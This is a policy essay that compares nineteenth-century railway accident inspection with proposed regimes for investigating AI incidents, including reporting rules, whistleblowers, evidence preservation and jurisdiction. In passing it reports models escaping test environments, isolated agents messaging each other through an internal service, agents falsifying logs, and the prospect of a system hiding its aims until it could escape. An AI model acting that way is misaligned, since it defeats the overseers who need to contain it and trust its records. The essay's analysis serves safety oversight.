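In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes one agency that can both obtain information and require improvements. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24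 hours.

The agency would then help contain the danger and look for the cause. It would have extensive access to the system, including some access to its internal workings, and to the developer's documents and test results. Once it found the cause, it could require all relevant developers to strengthen their security, including those that had not had an incident. Before 1889, the Board of Trade could only send a circular to railway companies that had not had an accident.

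Ortega cites existing American practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms to justify each part. Ortega reasons that these industries can also kill thousands of people in a short time, so their incident rules are a sensible starting point. The definition of an incident is the best part of the proposal, because it covers near misses and the developer knows in advance what it must report. But a developer that made only vague claims in its case would have fewer incidents to report, so the agency would have to examine the cases before relying on them. The proposal covers only systems already available to the public. Ortega accepts that a developer could write the same kind of case for internal use, and covering most of the July agents would have required that extension.

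In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA regulates safety, so the NTSB was free to criticise the FAA after the collision near Reagan National Airport. An agency that did both jobs could act faster, but it would sometimes have to investigate the failure of a safeguard it had chosen.

This conflict is the main argument for an independent AI accident investigator like the NTSB. The law would give it access to evidence but no power to punish or make rules, and would bar courts from using its findings to decide who should pay damages. Engineers would then have less reason to hide their mistakes from it. In aviation, NASA also runs a separate system for confidential reports of near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI version could collect early warnings like the one OpenAI received on 27 June.

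An investigator that can only make recommendations needs someone to receive them. The RAIB sends its recommendations to a regulator with legal powers, but the United States has no federal regulator of frontier AI. If Congress created the investigator before a regulator, the investigator would be in much the same position as the railway inspecting officers before 1889. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could receive the recommendations, if the law required the Under Secretary to answer each one publicly. Congress would also have to establish the investigator by statute, because a presidential order did not protect the Cyber Safety Review Board.

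A private foundation could start work without waiting for a legislature. Donors would pay for a permanent staff of investigators, who could only publish their findings and name companies that refused to cooperate. The foundation could pay salaries closer to what AI companies offer, and a new administration could not dismiss its staff. Developers might also speak more frankly to a body that could not fine them. METR and Redwood have already shown that outsiders can produce a useful report in a few weeks.

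The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has used publicity to influence carmakers. It crashes new cars and publishes the ratings, and manufacturers change their designs to score better. The Institute can buy any car it wants to test from a dealer. An AI foundation could test released models in the same way, but it could not buy an unreleased model or the logs of a failed test. A company with something serious to hide could refuse to cooperate, and the only consequence would be that the foundation named it publicly. A foundation would therefore be most useful for incidents that the developer was willing to discuss, or where the victim had good records, as Hugging Face did.

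These designs are compatible. A foundation could start now and train the people a public body would later need. It should not take money from the companies it investigates, and it would need to publish the terms of access for every inquiry, as METR and Redwood did.

### Secrets, security, cost and overlap

Developers can reasonably object that an investigator would see their trade secrets. A frontier model's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and investigators sometimes leave to work for competitors. The FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly compliance audits offer a workable solution. The developer could make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. It could remove secrets from the published report, but would have to describe and justify each removal. For the assessors' reports, officials could also ask the Under Secretary to review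 a redaction they consider excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

The Tempe investigation is better evidence that an investigator can share lessons while protecting a company's secrets. The NTSB explained how Uber's software had failed without publishing the software. An AI investigator would usually need to reveal about the same level of detail. Other companies need to know that an internal service let isolated agents exchange messages, but not how OpenAI trained the agents.

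Security is a harder problem. An agency that held the weights of several frontier models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. It could avoid most of this danger by leaving the weights with the developer and running its tests there, as long as the law required the developer to keep them. A report on an AI break-in might also teach others how to repeat it. Investigators could withhold the details that would make this possible until the affected companies had fixed the flaws, which is normal practice in computer security. That risk justifies delaying or removing parts of a report, but not exempting everything a developer submits from public disclosure, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does.

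Cost is a bigger problem for the investigator than for the companies. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI can afford to answer questions about an accident, and the bills' thresholds exempt most small companies. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for the Under Secretary's office, and the fees developers pay under it would cover only the cost of registering them. An AI investigator might have few major inquiries at first, and the RAIB manages with about 40 staff. But it would need many more people than the RAIB who understand model training, and AI companies pay such people very well.

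The complaint about duplicated regulators has some merit. If all these laws and bills were in force, an American developer might have to report the same incident to California, New York, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Homeland Security and the EU's AI Office. The deadlines would range from two to 15 days, and each law would define "incident" differently. In the first days, the same few engineers would be trying to contain the damage and fill in the forms.

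The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports instead. Sharing one report among several authorities is sensible, but the bill would remove the state duties without ensuring that anything replaces them. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules but left the ban on state laws in place, developers might not have to report incidents anywhere in the United States. California's SB 53 is safer because it allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet their state reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. The state duty therefore lapses only when a federal one exists.

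Overlapping investigations are a bigger problem than overlapping reports. Several agencies can read the same report, but if each interviews the same engineer separately, the engineer may become more guarded each time. Legislators could name one lead investigator for each incident and let the other agencies ask questions through it.

### Protecting the people who know

An investigator with no power to demand evidence depends on people inside the company to report problems, and those people may lose a great deal by doing so. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the restriction after journalists revealed it.

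California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

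Protecting only safety staff leaves a serious gap. The on-call employees who handled OpenAI's alert on 27 June would have a good claim to protection, but a researcher on the team that noticed agents using a message board in May might not, even though that observation was the earliest known warning. Contractors and outside evaluators would not be protected because they are not employees.

European whistleblower protection covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees. But it protects reports of legal breaches, so an engineer who reports a danger that no rule forbids has less protection.

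According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), section 113 of that draft federal law would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. The sponsors left this out when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an employee could too, but it gives no remedy to an employee who is identified and fired. It might leave California's whistleblower protection in place, since retaliation against staff is not clearly among the three subjects it would bar states from regulating, but a court would probably have to decide.

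The other two House bills have no whistleblower clause either. The AI Incident Reporting Act gives the most protection to what a company tells the government, but it bars the use of a report in court only in cases against the developer that submitted it. An engineer whose mistake appeared in the report would not have the same protection, and the Secretary could also make that engineer testify under oath. Victorian signalmen who answered an inspector's questions were in a similar position after 1871.

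## Where the railway comparison breaks down

The railway inspectors may have mattered less than their reports suggest, since cost, lawsuits and public anger may have led to most of the safety improvements. Railway investigators also had advantages that AI investigators lack, such as wreckage that anyone could see and accidents that recurred in much the same form for decades.

### The American test

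American railways also faced lawsuits and angry newspaper coverage, but the federal government had no power to investigate their accidents until 1910. Comparing the two countries is therefore the best available test of whether inspectors made a difference.

The closest American equivalent was the Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners, which the state created in 1869. Like the British inspectors, it investigated accidents and published recommendations. Charles Francis Adams, one of its three members, effectively ran it for ten years. The biographical entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)* describes the board as having prestige but "little effective power".

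In the Revere collision of August 1871, an express ran into the back of a local train standing at a station. The express driver had about 800 feet to stop and only hand brakes, and he slowed from 25 or 30 miles an hour to about 10. Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) describes a meeting that the commissioners then held with railroad managers. One manager staked his professional reputation on the superiority of the hand brake, but the companies gave way.

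| Massachusetts railroads | Locomotives with continuous brakes | Cars with continuous brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 93 | 415 |
| September 1873 | 194 | 709 |
| September 1874 | 313 | 997 |
| About 1879 | 473 | 1,669 |

The state's railroads reported about 1,800 passenger cars in 1878, so roughly nine in ten had continuous brakes within eight years of the collision. In the United Kingdom at the end of 1878, about one carriage in five had them.

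This counts against the idea that British inspectors were unusually effective, but it supports their method, since Adams, like them, had no power to compel anyone. Massachusetts had an easier task, with a small fraction of Britain's carriages and no dispute over which brake to use. About three-quarters of its braked locomotives used the Westinghouse brake. The British inspectors also had some influence there, because Adams had read Captain Tyler's reports and quoted them at length. Adams also had an interest in believing that his publicity had worked.

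Britain was ahead of the United States in signalling. By 1879 only one or two American railroads used the English block system. Adams thought traffic explained the difference. In 1870 one London station handled 650 trains a day, while Boston's six stations together handled about 385. He wrote that British companies adopted the block system only when their traffic forced them to. If he was right, heavy traffic did more to spread the block system than twenty years of inspectors' reports.

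The figures for passenger deaths are inconclusive. From 1870 to 1877, train accidents killed about one passenger in every 14.5 million carried in Britain. The Massachusetts rate from 1872 to 1879 was one in 13 million, which implies about 21 deaths. But only two passengers had died in such accidents there in the seven years before a derailment at Wollaston in October 1878, so a single accident can greatly change a small state's rate. For the United States as a whole, Adams had to guess the number of passengers. American records also listed four injuries for every death, against 25 in Britain, so they probably left out most minor injuries.

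### What compulsion did for American railway workers

Figures for workers are better, and the American ones allow a test that the British ones don't, because the United States made automatic couplers compulsory while the British government dropped safer couplings from its 1889 bill. The U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, known as the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, applied to companies working across state lines. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*, it took full effect only in 1900 because companies short of money could not spare the cars that needed refitting.

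Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for train crews in Britain and the United States. The British figures include shunters.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| United States, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| United States, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

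American coupling deaths fell by more than half, almost to the British rate, while British coupling deaths fell by about a fifth. The Act does not explain all of the American decline. Companies began fitting the new equipment after 1888 because it also saved labour, and more than half of the decline had happened by 1895. Brakes had also spread without federal law. According to Stanford University notes on railroad history, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891.

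Over the same twelve years, the British death rate from all causes nearly halved, while the American rate fell by only a seventh. By 1901 an American trainman was more than three times as likely to die at work as a British one. This difference can't simply be credited to the inspectors, because they seldom investigated deaths among staff. American lines also carried more freight, which was more dangerous to handle, and had poorer track and fewer signals.

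Financial pressure seems to have done a great deal to make railway work safer. A worker's death cost an American railroad perhaps $200 until 1908, when Congress made it easier for railway workers' families to sue. The cost then rose to about $2,000. Railroad workers' death rates fell steadily after 1910, but Congress also let the Interstate Commerce Commission investigate accidents that year, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. However, most states also made employers in other industries pay for injuries, and the death rate in steelmaking fell by two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39 without an equivalent federal investigator. Aldrich attributes the general improvement largely to the higher cost of accidents.

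The cost of accidents was not enough by itself to make companies install safeguards. The railroad at Wollaston had electric signals on part of its line, but had left one set of points unconnected to them to save money. The derailment there cost it more than $300,000. Colonel Yolland concluded in 1864 that companies found it cheaper to pay for the occasional disaster than to install safeguards, and William Galt, a member of Britain's Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, came to much the same view in 1877.

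### What public anger produces by itself

In 1853 a driver at Norwalk, Connecticut, missed a signal and ran his train into the gap left by an open drawbridge, and 46 people died. Connecticut's legislature happened to be in session and passed a law requiring every train to stop before every drawbridge. The law was still in force in 1879.

Stopping trains before drawbridges did not remove the danger. In 1862 a train near Boston stopped at a station just before a drawbridge, then moved at walking pace into the open gap, killing six people. The remedy was to interlock the bridge with its signals, so that nobody could open it while the signals showed clear. In 1871 a New York grand jury nevertheless recommended Connecticut's stopping rule after a collision on a drawbridge at New Hamburg. The river was frozen and the bridge had not opened. The collision happened because a broken axle threw an oil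 car into the path of an express.

Adams blamed the American way of investigating, in which coroners' juries handled most accidents and "the same man never investigates two accidents". British inspectors were often ignored, but they recommended the right three safeguards for decades, so Parliament had something useful to enact in 1889. Investigators may therefore help mainly by identifying the right remedies, rather than by getting companies to adopt them faster.

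After overhead electric wires killed people in New York in the late 1880s, the city forced companies to bury the wires. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for a ban on his competitors' alternating current, although high voltage is dangerous with either kind of current. An AI company could use a rival's accident in the same way. Without an independent account of the cause, legislators would find it hard to tell whether the company was right.

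From 1881 New York's fire insurers also published rules for electrical wiring and charged less to insure buildings that followed them. In 1898 a laboratory that the insurers supported began listing approved devices. AI insurers could similarly base rules and discounts on an investigator's findings, which would give companies some financial incentive to follow recommendations before any regulator acted.

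### Evidence in the developer's hands

A derailed train is harder to hide than an AI incident, whose evidence sits on the developer's computers, but railway companies also had some control over the evidence. The wreckage lay on company land, and company workers cleared it away, often before an inspector arrived. Inspectors had a legal right of entry, and a law could give investigators similar access to AI records, although it would not help where no record had been made.

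*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might lack the tools to find out. Aircraft avoid this problem because flight recorders automatically store thousands of measurements.

Much of the technology for recording what AI models do already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor running models, verify what they are and enforce limits on them. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one big provider already uses. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. They also assume that the operator cooperates, but a company that wanted to mislead an investigator could misstate which model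 it had been running.

There is no agreed list of what an AI developer should preserve after an incident. The difficulties of the July 2026 inquiry suggest a minimum:

- the exact weights of the model, and the software that ran it;
- its standing instructions, its tools and the settings that control randomness in its output;
- a copy of the computer environment in which it was working;
- complete logs of its inputs, outputs and actions, stored where the model cannot alter them;
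- every alert, and the staff's messages about it.

Cryptography can help protect the logs. A computer can reduce any file to a short string of characters called a hash, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. If a developer sent an outside body the hash of its logs every hour, an investigator could later recompute each hash and see whether anyone had edited the logs since. This would not catch a log that was false from the start, like those that agents falsified in July. To catch those, a separate machine has to record what the agents do.

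AI behaviour may also not recur when tested again. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to a break-in on one run and nothing unusual on the next. An investigator can repeat the test many times. If a model misbehaves on average once in every 1,000 runs, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. The investigator can then remove one suspected cause, repeat the runs and see whether the rate falls.

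AI incidents are easier to re-enact than railway accidents. When Hutchinson re-enacted the Armagh accident, the original brake van no longer existed. An investigator can rerun an incident thousands of times with a preserved model, without hurting anyone, if the model is properly isolated. The model may still behave differently if it detects a test, so an accurate copy of the original environment is as important as the weights.

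These problems change what the law should require. The main change is that a developer's duty to preserve evidence should begin automatically when it discovers an incident. Incidents involving models that anyone can download are harder to investigate. If a criminal runs one on a private computer, the developer has no logs, and the criminal can delete any kept on that computer. An investigator might only be able to test the same model and examine the victim's records.

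### Whether AI failures repeat

Inspectors could recommend the same safeguards for decades because railways kept failing in the same ways. Of 755 British accidents that the Board's officers investigated between 1874 and 1878, 406 were collisions of some kind. A recommendation that one company ignored in 1862 still applied in 1867.

AI developers replace their models within months, and a flaw in one model may not exist in the next. A report that explained only why a particular model misbehaved could be out of date by the time anyone read it.

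The circumstances around a model change more slowly than the model itself. Models escaped from test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and OpenAI's staff resumed testing after warnings they had not fully understood. In 2018, Uber relied on one employee, who was distracted, to supervise a self-driving test car. At Abbots Ripton in 1876, a signalman mistook the first sign of frozen signals for a driver's disobedience. These were failures of isolation, supervision and the handling of alarms, and recommendations about them should outlast any one model. Investigators would do better to classify AI incidents by the safeguard that failed than by the model involved.

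A flaw in a popular AI model is present in every copy at once, whereas a badly designed junction endangered only the trains that used it. Waymo's school bus recall, for example, covered more than 3,000 cars with the same software. A correction can reach every copy just as quickly, but it may not work. Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update. Railway inspectors could wait several years for a pattern to emerge, but an AI investigator may have to treat the first case as the start of a pattern and issue a warning before the inquiry is complete.

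### Forty-nine years is too long

Parliament took 49 years to go from appointing inspectors who could only advise railway companies to passing a law that compelled the companies to act. An equal delay for AI, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would last until 2071. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that earlier technologies spread slowly enough for rules to catch up. The spindle, for example, took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe.

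Most of the delay in railway safety reform was political. The inspectors usually reported within weeks, and Parliament acted within three months of the Armagh accident. The fast pace of AI development is therefore a better argument against waiting for legal compulsion than against investigating incidents.

Making inspection compulsory earlier does not guarantee earlier safety, as the history of American steamboats shows. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress made inspection compulsory that year. But the law did not define a safe boiler, and local judges appointed inspectors who applied different standards. In 1852, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned, Congress added pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400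 people aboard, exploded and killed over 1,700 of them. Congress did not create a central inspection service with power to investigate accidents until 1871.

Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology may also regulate the wrong feature of it. In 1865 Parliament limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, and two in towns, with a person walking ahead carrying a red flag. It had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the limits also applied to light motor cars until 1896. The American Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, by contrast, required too little. Medicines had to be labeled accurately, but makers did not have to prove that the medicines were safe or worked.

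Current AI laws may have a similar weakness, because many apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ansari points out that developers can get more ability from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. One design might need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to manage a task that another could manage with 10<sup>24</sup>. An investigator's remit should therefore depend on what happened in the incident, whatever the size of the training run.

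The Acts of 1889 and 1893 both required particular kinds of railway equipment, and they worked reasonably well because engineers had tested that equipment for years beforehand. They are counterexamples to Brookings, which claims that governments regulated the effects of railways and left the technology itself alone, and argues that governments should treat other technologies the same way.

### Accidents that allow no second attempt

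Investigating an accident helps prevent the next one only if people are still able to act on the findings. Some researchers fear that an AI system could permanently escape human control, or help someone release an engineered disease that kills a large part of the population. A report published weeks after either disaster would be useless. No railway accident could cause comparable harm.

The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first. If one escape in every hundred were catastrophic, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the first ten was, which would give investigators ten opportunities to find and correct a common fault. This is a good reason to investigate escapes that hurt nobody. The 1871 Act similarly required railway companies to report derailments without casualties.

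But the calculation assumes that the danger stays the same from one escape to the next. As models become more capable, the eleventh escape could be much more dangerous than the first ten. A system that hid its aims until it could succeed might also produce no earlier escape to investigate. Investigation cannot be the main protection against such accidents. Somebody must judge the system before it runs, as inspecting officers judged new lines, and must have the power to stop it from running.

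### Borders and secrecy

A British railway accident happened in one place, and the railway company was subject to the same Parliament as the inspector. An AI incident can involve a developer in California, servers in several countries and victims in others, so the investigator with the strongest legal powers may have no authority over the company that holds the evidence.

American railways had a milder version of this problem. Massachusetts could not investigate beyond its borders, and even federal law left gaps. The Federal Railroad Administration records that the 1893 Act originally covered only locomotives and cars moving interstate traffic, so a brakeman could work among both covered and uncovered cars. Congress extended the Act in 1903 to all vehicles on lines used for interstate commerce.

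Aviation went further than the railways when countries agreed, in the mid-twentieth century, on rules for investigating air accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built and registered it can take part. AI would need a different rule for choosing the lead country, because an incident may have no single location. The country where the developer keeps the model and its logs would often be the most practical choice, provided that the victims' countries could send investigators.

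People can use published findings from abroad without a treaty. Tyler had no authority in Boston, but Adams could use his reports on brakes and interlocking to argue with Massachusetts railway managers. An AI report that identified the failed safeguard would be just as useful to a developer in another country.

Publication does little to stop governments from hiding their own accidents. Ansari found none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Even in countries with a civilian investigator, military systems would probably be outside its reach. The railway model doesn't address this problem, because the Board of Trade dealt with private companies that wanted Parliament's permission to build. States might still warn each other about shared dangers, but that would depend on diplomacy.

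### Who employs the experts

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that an investigator would examine. Steamboat inspection had the same difficulty. The 1838 Act sensibly barred anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats from serving as an inspector, but most people who understood steamboats had such an interest, so judges sometimes appointed inspectors of doubtful competence.

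Britain recruited its railway inspectors from army officers whom the state had already trained as engineers. AI has no equivalent group of that size. Governments and universities employ some people who test models, but few who have trained a frontier model.

An investigator may not need many such people. Adams was a lawyer by training. The NTSB explained the Tempe crash without knowing why Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian. Winfield and colleagues describe accident inquiries as the work of mixed teams, whose permanent staff know how to investigate and bring in specialists when needed. They add that airlines and hospitals carry out most investigations themselves, often within days or weeks, and leave only major accidents to a national body. In England's health service, staff report more than two million safety incidents a year, far too many for any central office to investigate.

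AI developers could divide the work in the same way, with safety staff who do not report to the product's managers. The public investigator would then check a sample of the internal inquiries and take over the serious ones. This would have been risky at Uber in 2018, which had no safety division, so the investigator would also need to confirm that a company could investigate itself.

Placing public inspectors inside companies would give them knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. American meat inspectors have worked inside slaughterhouses since 1906. The largest meatpackers at first opposed the 1906 law, then supported it when they saw that federal inspection could win back frightened customers at the taxpayer's expense. Working inside the plants made the inspectors easier for the industry to influence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to limit this risk by giving its resident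 inspectors offices at the power stations but having them report to managers elsewhere. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even an agency the size of Britain's RAIB could afford to do the same.
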